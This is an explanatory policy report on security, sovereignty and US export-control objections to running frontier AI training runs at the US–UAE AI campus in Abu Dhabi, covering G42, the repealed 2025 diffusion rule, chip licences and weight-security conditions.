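# Security and Sovereignty Objections to Running Frontier AI Training Outside the United States

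## What a frontier training run is and why it might be placed abroad

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. It occupies a large share of a developer's chips for weeks or months. In early 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Since then, several countries with plenty of power and money have offered American developers sites for the largest clusters. The biggest offer comes from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where work on a 5-gigawatt campus began in 2025. US legislators, national-security analysts and AI safety researchers object to putting frontier training there, citing risks that range from theft to missile attack.

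### Training, weights and serving

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random and are set by training. Computer chips run a batch of text or other data through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce that error. A training run repeats this step a great many times. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so the chips have to pool their results constantly. Developers therefore pack the chips close together and connect them with very fast networks.

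The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 500 trillion trillion operations on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year.

With that many chips, some fail in the middle of a run. Developers therefore save a checkpoint at intervals, which is a copy of the current weights and the records the training software needs to resume. They then lose hours of work instead of months when something breaks. Checkpoints also matter for security, because a late one is nearly the finished model, and anyone who copies its weights can run it. These checkpoints are stored at the site well before the run ends, so moving the finished model home on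 the last day does not remove the risk of theft.

Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer users' requests. A site that only serves a model still holds its weights. Users wait for a served model's replies, but nobody waits on the individual steps of a training run, so training can take place thousands of kilometres from the developer's office or its customers. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), training depends far less on location, while serving from nearby can improve performance and lower the cost of moving data. The paper is the first in a project on this subject funded by Google's charitable arm.

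It is unclear how much being close to users matters, even for serving a model. Signals travel through fibre at roughly 200,000 km a second, and Epoch AI calculates that one takes 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York and about four times as long to reach Tokyo. Generating a thousand-word answer takes about ten seconds, so a person typing a question would hardly notice the delay, though self-driving cars and some video games may need faster replies. The case for serving Asia and Africa from the Gulf therefore rests more on bandwidth costs, and on governments that want their data kept nearby, than on speed. None of these is a reason to train models there. A developer would train in Abu Dhabi for power and money, and could train equally well in Texas if Texas offered both in time.

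### How much computing a gigawatt buys

Developers describe their largest sites by electrical power, because power usually limits what they can build. A site that draws one gigawatt continuously uses about as much electricity as the city of Seattle. Most of a site's power goes to racks of chips. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 Blackwell-generation chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre.

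ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* calculates that a 400-megawatt site can hold at most 2,154 of these racks. That makes about 155,000 chips, or some 390,000 for a full gigawatt. The calculation allows only a tenth of the power for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI, which surveys real sites from satellite images and permits, finds that a whole facility draws 20 to 50% more power than its computing equipment, which lowers the count to between 290,000 and 360,000 chips per gigawatt. A fair working estimate for this generation is 300,000 to 400,000. Later chips do more work per watt, so a gigawatt will support more computing in 2028 than it does now.

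### The Abu Dhabi campus and its builder

The presidents of the UAE and the United States attended the unveiling of the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), set out plans for 5 gigawatts of capacity on ten square miles, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's present demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). The Emirati company G42 builds the campus and operates it with American partners. The two governments reserved the computing power for US hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale, and for other cloud providers approved by both governments.

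Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the UAE-US AI campus. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners, and pairs the project with Emirati investment in OpenAI's American data centres. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that in early December G42's data-centre company finished the two buildings that will house this capacity and began commissioning.

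The other 4 gigawatts may not be built on the campus. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that Iran's attacks on the Gulf had prompted a redesign (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country. The $30 billion first phase would go ahead largely as before, with added protection against air attack. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. Dispersing the sites would do little harm to serving models, but it matters more for training because links between distant sites add points of failure. A developer who wanted one large cluster in the UAE would then probably have to fit the run into Stargate UAE's single gigawatt.

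The first buildings of Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi are too small for a record training run, and the complete gigawatt would be borderline. Epoch AI projected 250,000 H100-equivalents at the site for December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028. Extrapolating from Grok 4, it estimates that the largest run of 2027 would need about 2.5 million, or fewer if the run lasts longer. The largest site in operation, Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis, already has nearly 1.5 million, and the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Stargate UAE could still be the biggest site available to OpenAI. No other OpenAI location in Epoch AI's table has a higher projected figure, although the table gives no future capacity for several of OpenAI's American sites under construction.

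The published plans do not promise any such run. The Commerce Department advertised fast service to the nearly half of humanity living within 3,200 km of the site. G42's announcement, carried in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, described a hub for computing capacity and "low-latency inferencing".

G42 is an Abu Dhabi group of AI companies that includes Khazna, which builds and runs data centres, and Core42, which sells cloud computing and AI infrastructure. G42's investors include Microsoft, Mubadala (an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund) and the American private-equity firm Silver Lake. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. He also chairs MGX, an AI investment company that Mubadala and G42 set up in March 2024, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, and he heads the government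 council on AI that announced it. A foreign developer in Abu Dhabi would therefore deal with the same man as landlord, investor and senior security official of the host government, a combination that is rare among American landlords.

### Export licences and country groups

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which items need one. It sorts countries into groups and applies different rules to each. Group A:5 receives the most favourable treatment. The D groups contain countries that raise a specific concern, such as chemical and biological weapons (D:3) or missile technology (D:4). China is in D:5, the group for countries under a US arms embargo.

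The most advanced AI chips formally need a licence for every destination, but BIS enforces this only for certain D-group countries and for companies with a headquarters or parent in D:5 or Macau. An American company can therefore ship such chips to its own data centre in Britain or Norway without a licence.

The UAE has a regime of its own. In July 2026 BIS moved the country out of D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, through a rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). That step alone would have ended enforcement of the chip licence, so BIS wrote the requirement back in and exempted only the recipients on an approved-entity list:

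- agencies of the UAE government, including its armed forces;
- G42 and Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Anthropic is not on the list, and Khazna is not named on it. Other companies can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts before then; to keep it, they must become US companies or apply again. According to The Next Web's summary of a Bloomberg report, G42's executives have already held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

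### The objections and the case for going

The objections come from different quarters:

- Spies, intruders or the site's own staff could steal the weights, a danger that AI safety researchers stress because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards.
- The host government could use its laws to demand data or to change how the site operates, and national-security analysts raise this about close allies as well as about the Gulf.
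- G42 once relied on Chinese technology, and members of Congress doubt that it has broken with Chinese companies for good.
- Chinese companies could obtain the chips through smugglers or rent them over a network, which worries legislators and specialists in export controls.
- A missile or drone could wreck the cluster, as military and security analysts have warned with more force since Iranian strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026.
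- If much of America's AI computing stood abroad, the host countries would gain leverage over Washington in a dispute, a concern of foreign-policy analysts at Brookings and elsewhere.

Several of these risks grow with the size of the site. The minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee warned that the UAE could build some of the world's most powerful AI supercomputers once the Commerce Department had dropped its earlier caps on chips. Brookings asks which kinds of work can safely go to which countries, and treats none of the risks as a reason to rule out every foreign site.

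The companies involved and officials in both governments argue for building in the Gulf. The Gulf states have abundant energy, while American developers can wait years for a grid connection. They also issue permits quickly and face little local opposition. Their sovereign funds can pay for construction that would strain a private developer, and the UAE has promised matching investment in American data centres. Supporters also make a diplomatic argument. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, and a Gulf state that Washington turned away could buy from Chinese suppliers instead.

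Anyone judging a proposal to put a developer's largest run in Abu Dhabi has to weigh these gains against the risks, and some checks can rule the proposal out early. The law comes first, because a site is no use for training if it cannot receive chips or might lose its permission halfway through construction. The operator's record and who else could use the chips come next, because US permission depends heavily on both. If the proposal passes these checks, the developer has to ask whether it could protect the weights, what the host government could do to a running cluster, and whether the site would withstand an attack. The comparison with building at home should come last, when it is clear how much risk the extra power would have to justify.

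## The 2025 diffusion rule: limits on where AI computing power could stand

In January 2025, during the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It limited how much AI computing power could be installed in each country and what share of its own chips an American company could place abroad. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 BIS deleted most of it. Although the limits no longer apply, they are still the most detailed figures the US government has set for how much AI computing may leave the country. Members of Congress have since written location conditions into bills.

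### Three groups of countries

BIS required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then waived it for some countries, limited it for others and made it nearly impossible to get for the rest. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation, lists 18 close allies alongside the United States: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A company based in one of these 19 countries could receive chips in any of them without a licence if it first certified that it would not pass them on to buyers elsewhere.

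BIS would apply a presumption of denial to any shipment to China, the other D:5 countries or Macau, and to any company with its headquarters or parent there.

All other countries fell in between. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, counts more than 120 of them. They included the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but also India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland. Only ten of the European Union's 27 member states were on the favoured list.

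For this middle group, BIS capped the computing power each country could receive under licence between 2025 and 2027 at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. BIS also exempted small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put this exemption at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. That works out to about 15,800 TPP per chip, which is the class of the H100, and a country cap of about 50,000 chips.

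The 2 million that Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE by January 2028 would be forty times the cap. BIS would normally have approved applications until a country reached its cap and refused them afterwards. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could have had its cap doubled, but even the doubled cap would have been far below the Stargate UAE projection.

### Two ways past the country cap

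Large data centres in the middle group would have depended on BIS approving companies in advance as validated end users. An approved company could receive chips without a licence for each shipment, and those chips did not count against the host country's cap. Approval could be national, covering a single country, or universal, covering sites almost anywhere.

| Route into a middle-group country | Who could use it | Limit, in chips equal to an H100 |
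|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any buyer without a parent in D:5 or Macau | About 1,700 a year, without a licence |
| Individual licences | Any buyer without a parent in D:5 or Macau | About 50,000 for the whole country up to 2027 |
| National validated end user | A company approved for that country | About 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Universal validated end user | A company based in the US or one of the 18 allies | A share of the company's own worldwide fleet |

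G42 could have applied for national status if the UAE and US governments had first reached an agreement. Its allowance at the end of 2026 would have been about 270,000 chips, slightly more than the 250,000 that Epoch AI projected at Stargate UAE for December. But its 2027 allowance, the last in the schedule, would have been less than a sixth of what the site should hold by January 2028. A shared campus might have grown larger, because several companies could each have held an allowance in the same country, but no single owner could have filled a one-gigawatt campus with chips.

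If either government withdrew from that agreement, BIS could revoke the national approvals that rested on it and also stop universal users from operating in the country. A developer's right to receive chips would therefore have depended on diplomacy that it did not control.

Universal status was meant for companies such as Microsoft or Google. BIS promised to decide complete applications within 30 days, and an approved company had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a data centre in a new location. In return it accepted limits on where its chips stood:

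- at least 50% of its AI computing power in the United States, if it was an American company;
- at least 75% in the United States and the 18 allies together;
- at most 7% in any one country outside that group.

An American company that did not want these conditions could have applied for a licence for each shipment. BIS would have presumed approval for companies based in the 19 countries. But the licences would generally have lasted only a year, and the text is unclear on whether chips sent to an American company in the UAE would have counted against the Emirati cap. Few developers would have started a multi-year construction project on those terms.

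### What the 7% limit would have meant for a gigawatt in the UAE

Suppose an American company with universal status wants to own one gigawatt of AI chips in the UAE. That gigawatt can be at most 7% of its fleet, so the company must own at least 14.3 gigawatts of similar chips in total (1 ÷ 0.07). At least 7.1 of those gigawatts must be in the United States, and at least 10.7 in the United States and the 18 allies together. The company could put about 2.6 more gigawatts in other middle-group countries.

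To comply with the rule, a company that owned the 2 million H100-equivalents projected for Stargate UAE would need a worldwide fleet of 28.6 million. The part of that fleet outside the UAE would fill about seven sites the size that Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana is expected to reach by January 2028. A company that owned the full 5-gigawatt campus would need 71 gigawatts of capacity worldwide.

The assumption of similar chips matters because BIS counted processing performance, not electricity. A new site abroad would usually have newer chips than the company's average chip at home. If the chips in Abu Dhabi did twice as much work per watt as the rest, the company would need 26.6 gigawatts elsewhere instead of 13.3. The ratio would improve as the company replaced old chips at home.

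BIS counted chips that belonged to a company, its parents and its subsidiaries, so if a developer rented chips in Abu Dhabi from a cloud company, they would have counted against the cloud company's limit. If three companies had split the gigawatt equally, each would have needed only 4.8 gigawatts worldwide. The 7% limit therefore restricted how much of its own computing power each owner could place in a country, but did not cap the total the country could host.

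The 50% floor would probably have constrained few American companies, since most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States. The 7% ceiling was much more restrictive for a company that wanted most of its foreign computing power in one place, and a frontier training run needs its chips together.

Another condition would have directly affected the Abu Dhabi campus. If the owner of the chips had universal status, a separate company operating them needed it too, and only companies based in the 19 countries could get it. G42 could not have qualified, so an American owner would have had to run its own machines in Abu Dhabi or hire another approved company. Any other firm involved in running the site would have had to certify that it met the parts of the guidelines under its control.

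### Limits on training and on the weights themselves

Validated end users that met all of these percentages would still have needed authorisation from BIS to train a controlled AI model, "in whole or in part", outside the 19 countries. BIS placed no such limit on inference, so a company with a 14.3-gigawatt fleet could have served its models from a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, but it would have needed authorisation to train a frontier model there.

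The models in question were closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private, and were trained with at least 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) operations, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took five times as many, so a frontier run would have been well above that threshold.

BIS allowed the computing threshold to rise as open models improved. The rule exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best model with published weights. If the best open model performed as well as one that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, closed models below that figure would be exempt. The logic is that there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download one just as good. The leading developers' largest training runs would have stayed above the threshold for as long as those developers stayed ahead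 of open models.

The rule left a sizeable gap by letting approved companies fine-tune a controlled model abroad, which means training a finished model further, with up to 25% of the operations used in the original training. For a model the size of Grok 4, that is 1.25 × 10^26 operations, more than the threshold at which a model became controlled. An approved developer could have done the main run in Texas and a very large amount of later training in Abu Dhabi without seeking permission.

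BIS also controlled the export of model weights, separately from chips, under control-list number 4E091. Sending a controlled model's weights to any other country required a licence, which BIS would by default refuse if the recipient came from outside the 19 countries. Companies from those 19 countries were exempt and could keep weights in any country except Macau and those in Country Group D:5, provided the building met the security standards.

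Training abroad would not have avoided the control. US export law covers some foreign-made goods made with American technology, and BIS extended this to weights produced on controlled chips. A model trained in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia hardware would have been subject to US export rules from the start, as would any fine-tuned version. BIS also warned cloud companies that training a controlled model for a customer from outside the 19 countries carried a substantial risk of helping that customer break the law.

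### Security standards for approved sites

BIS attached a long list of security conditions to validated status. The main ones for buildings, weights and staff would have applied from 15 January 2026, eight months after the rest of the rule. A data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The rule barred windows in server halls and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or a perimeter intrusion alarm, with a response within 15 minutes.

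The conditions on weights were more unusual. An approved company had to store them on machines that no other organisation used. It also had to determine how fast data needed to leave through each connection that gave access to the weights, and cap the connection at that speed. If a thief could still copy the whole model through it within six months, the company could offer only a narrow interface there, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers. For example, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying a terabyte in six months requires only about 63 kilobytes a second, less than an ordinary home internet connection can carry, so almost any general-purpose link to the machines would have failed this test.

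BIS wanted all staff with unescorted access to be vetted. Companies had to exclude former employees of Chinese government, intelligence or military bodies and run extra checks on people who had worked for Chinese companies. The company itself could have no ties to the Chinese military and had to end its dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment. An applicant for national status also had to show how it would prove that its chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

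One condition required approved companies to have procedures to prevent the seizure of their chips, including, by implication, seizure by the host government. BIS did not describe such a procedure, and it is hard to think of one that would work against a government on its own territory.

### Reasons for the rule and objections to it

BIS based the rule on the risk that advanced models could be misused. The opening of the rule, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI could support military and intelligence work, powerful cyber operations and mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS also expected large economic and social benefits if vetted companies ran the models under secure conditions, so it chose to distribute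 chips through those companies rather than keep them all in the United States. The rule also aimed to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* by the law firm Jenner & Block.

The White House expected the rule to place little burden on ordinary buyers. Universities, hospitals and research organisations mostly place orders below the limit of 1,700 chips, and the rule would have made these orders easier to place.

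Industry and partner governments objected to the diffusion rule. Nvidia attacked it on the day it appeared, arguing that it would cover technology already common in gaming computers and weaken American competitiveness. The European Commission objected that it restricted chips for some member states and not others. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that customers in the middle group of countries would turn to China if they could not count on American supply. He asked the new administration to drop the numerical caps but keep the security standards.

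Microsoft's proposal deserves separate treatment from the general complaint because caps and standards deal with different risks. Vetted staff, guarded buildings and slow network links make it harder to steal weights or divert chips, and they work equally well whether a company keeps 5% or 50% of its computing in a country. A cap limits how much a company, and through it the United States, would lose if a host country turned hostile or came under attack, but it does not make any given building safer. Someone who worries mainly about theft can accept Microsoft's position, while someone who worries about dependence on the Gulf would need a cap of some kind, though there is no obvious reason why it should be 7%.

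The treatment of friendly countries was harder to defend. The middle group put Poland and Switzerland under the same cap as countries with much weaker ties to Washington, and even a doubled allowance would have left a country far short of a gigawatt. Gayed argues that the rule drove allied governments to negotiate with non-American suppliers. If so, the rule weakened BIS's own position, because a country that buys its chips elsewhere has no reason to accept American security conditions.

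### From the May 2025 announcement to repeal

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. The Abu Dhabi campus was unveiled two days later, on the day companies would have had to start complying.

The announcement did not change the regulation, which formally remained in place for another eighteen months. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked Congress's auditors to decide whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had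 to judge the risk of non-compliance themselves.

Since November 2023, BIS had required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the chips were going to a data centre elsewhere. For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule merged this requirement into its new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older one had lapsed too, so that a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country could now buy these chips without a licence.

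BIS settled the matter in guidance of 31 May 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the older requirement had remained in force throughout, and the promise of non-enforcement covered only the destination controls, for deals that involved no D:5 or Macau company. Genuine data-centre operators could keep using their existing chips until further notice. The guidance changed little for an American developer building its own site abroad, but it meant exporters had to find out who ultimately owned every company receiving the chips.

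The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies that use chips in other countries over a network. The repeal ended the formal requirement of a licence for every destination. BIS now requires licences for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with exceptions for some favoured countries, and for five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. In those five, companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

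Two parts of the diffusion rule survived, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One is an exception for companies that manufacture or store chips. The other, which matters more here, is BIS's claim of authority over advanced chips made with American technology anywhere in the world. BIS could therefore bring back a licence requirement for any country without first extending its authority. The November rule is also interim, open for comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS can revise it afterwards.

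### What applies to a foreign site today

No US export regulation now limits what share of its computing power an American company may keep abroad. BIS removed the whole programme of validated end users for data centres, as Gayed's list of the deletions shows. That programme contained the 50%, 75% and 7% figures and the bar on training frontier models outside the 19 countries. Export rules would now allow an American developer to put most of its chips in Norway and train its largest model there.

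As the Federal Register notice shows, the licence requirement that BIS kept for the most powerful chips in the UAE depended on the worldwide requirement, and in November BIS rewrote the paragraph containing the worldwide requirement. A developer in the UAE that is not on the July 2026 approved-entity list should therefore have its lawyers check that paragraph's current wording.

The control on weights is also gone. BIS never enforced it, and Morrison Foerster confirms that the November rule removed it from the control list. A developer no longer has to plan for a 4E091 licence when copying checkpoints between Abu Dhabi and the United States.

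BIS has not given up authority over models, however. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asserted control over an AI model itself and treated giving someone access to it as an export. Mayer Brown (2026) described both steps as novel, and they clearly departed from past practice. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had long not treated foreign customers' use of software on an American server as an export if they could not download it. If the department can control access to a model in this way, it could restrict a model trained or served abroad without first writing a new rule about weights. A developer planning a training run in Abu Dhabi for 2028 would have to allow for that possibility.

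## What the United States and the UAE agreed on security

No general US rule now limits where an American developer trains its models. The conditions on a training run in Abu Dhabi therefore come mostly from what the two governments arranged: a framework in May 2025, export licences that autumn, and the BIS rule of July 2026. The governments published few details. Much of what newspapers report about the deal, including the number of chips, comes from unnamed sources.

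### The framework of May 2025

The two governments call their arrangement the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The official text, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), is four short paragraphs long. The United States agreed to help launch the first gigawatt of the campus "while meeting robust US security standards", but the text names no specific standard. The governments also agreed to make Emirati investment in the United States easier and to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. No fuller text appears to be public.

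The U.S. Department of Commerce also reported that week that the UAE would take "stringent measures" against diversion. The two governments would also strengthen know-your-customer checks, which establish who is really behind an account.

The department was less clear about who would run the site. Its announcement describes a campus that G42 operates "in partnership with several US companies", but also quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, promising that American companies "will operate the data centers". A developer would need to settle this in its contract, because G42 would be a landlord if American companies run the buildings, but its employees may work beside the machines that hold the weights if it runs them jointly. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* said the plan was for American customers to use and sell computing power from a G42 facility, which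 is compatible with either arrangement.

The clearest obligation is financial. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE will "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would require Emirati backing for at least 5 gigawatts in the United States. This one-for-one match is much looser than the diffusion rule's 7% limit. The company with chips in Abu Dhabi also doesn't have to own the matching American data centres. The requirement brings investment to the United States but does not make the Emirati site safer.

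The White House also announced that the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and protect US technology from diversion. It did not say which laws the UAE would change or when.

The UAE has promised in writing to keep American chips away from Chinese buyers. None of these documents contains a broader promise to cut AI ties with China, although supporters of the deal often describe it as an exchange of chips for such a break. The firmest known commitment of that kind came from G42, which agreed to divest from Huawei before Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, quotes Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying that the new agreement "doesn't mean abandoning China". Soliman expected the UAE to follow American standards for chips and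 cloud computing while it kept trading with China.

### The reported chip numbers

The best-known figure in the deal, 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, comes from two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters (Malay Mail, 2025). They described a preliminary agreement that would last until at least 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would get a fifth of the chips, or 100,000 a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the rest. KSL noted that the White House and Commerce Department statements did not mention any increase in chip access.

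Over three years, the reported quota comes to 1.5 million chips. At 300,000 to 400,000 chips per gigawatt, these would use between 3.75 and 5 gigawatts, which is consistent with the size of the planned campus. G42's 300,000 chips would use up to one gigawatt.

Bloomberg's sources gave the same split. In *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein reported that G42 could eventually own the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s, about four times what the diffusion rule would have allowed. Two days before the campus was unveiled, their sources still did not know what security conditions Washington would attach. It was also unclear whether the administration would stop Chinese developers from training models on American chips in the UAE.

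### The licences of October and November 2025

The framework did not authorise any shipments. The UAE was still in Country Group D:4, so exporters needed a BIS licence for advanced AI chips. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the licence requirement for this group also covered a second, less powerful class of AI chip.

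BIS issued the first licences under the agreement in the autumn of 2025. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other American customers with projects in the UAE, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). A US official said the licences came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. Washington seems to have used chip licences to enforce the investment promise.

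G42 was reportedly not among the first recipients. A G42 spokesperson told Semafor that the company had "gold-standard" protections against diversion and could safely own advanced chips as well as house them (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). The distinction matters because American companies could have put their own chips in G42's buildings without G42 owning any.

G42 got its licence on 19 November 2025, together with Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives this figure for "both companies", which could be read as a shared total. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported from the department's emailed statement that the approval was for 35,000 chips "each".

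By the working estimate above, 35,000 chips would need about 90 to 120 megawatts, roughly half of the first phase of Stargate UAE. But according to The Next Web, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring all 200 megawatts of that phase online. The figures may differ because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that carries two Blackwell chips. If the licence counted modules, 35,000 of them would contain 70,000 chips, enough for about 200 megawatts. Either way, the licensed chips would use a small part of the planned gigawatt.

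The US Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish the requirements. It said that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests that the parties were still working out the details when the department announced the approvals. BIS would then monitor compliance.

One condition of the licences limited remote access from China to the chips, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a later critical analysis by Just Security, an American law and policy site.

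Deliveries were slow. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed that a first batch of Nvidia chips had arrived and more were on the way, but did not say how many.

### Security measures at G42's data centres

The UAE responded to American worries about diversion with a set of procedures it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes physical and cybersecurity protocols for Emirati organisations that acquire controlled American technology. Both governments would oversee these organisations, which would also undergo regular audits and checks by third parties. According to G42's part of the November announcement, reported in Oneindia's *UAE G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced AI Chips*, G42 developed the procedures and the Commerce Department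 approved them.

These descriptions do not include the protocols themselves, so an outsider cannot tell whether the protocols restrict who enters a server hall or how fast data can leave it, as the diffusion rule would have done. The descriptions are also mainly about keeping chips from unauthorised users. A system can do that well and still leave a developer's weights exposed to someone authorised to be in the building.

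In February 2026 G42 offered to build a monitoring system, called the common operating picture, that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of US export rules. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the company had agreed to build it voluntarily, using "cryptographic tracking and end-user verifications" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

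The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the system as tracking every workload and every token on a cluster in real time. A token is a word or part of a word that a language model reads or writes. If the system works as described, American officials could see much more about how chips in Abu Dhabi are used than they could under ordinary export controls.

It is unclear how far G42 has got. In April the State Department reported that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the system, but described the Regulated Technology Environment as already operational (Bloomberg's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)). The embassy calls the system a pilot.

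It is also unclear which chips the system covers. Helberg spoke of clusters that G42 uses and owns, which would leave out chips that Oracle or OpenAI owns on the same campus, while the embassy refers to American AI chips in the UAE generally. A developer whose training run is covered would want to know what the system records and who can read the records. Officials looking for Chinese users need to know who the customers are but don't need to see their checkpoints.

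The embassy also cites the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement of April 2024, which accompanied Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 and set binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. No published document extends those standards to another developer's training run.

### The BIS rule of July 2026

BIS changed the legal basis for these arrangements on 10 July 2026, when it moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. In the Federal Register, BIS cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support during the war with Iran and the quality of its export-control system. An American export control officer in the UAE works with the Emirati authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods.

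BIS exempted the recipients on the approved-entity list from the chip licence. It also granted some of them License Exception STA (Strategic Trade Authorization), which lets exporters send them many other controlled goods without individual licences. American companies can use it to bring in security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for their data centres.

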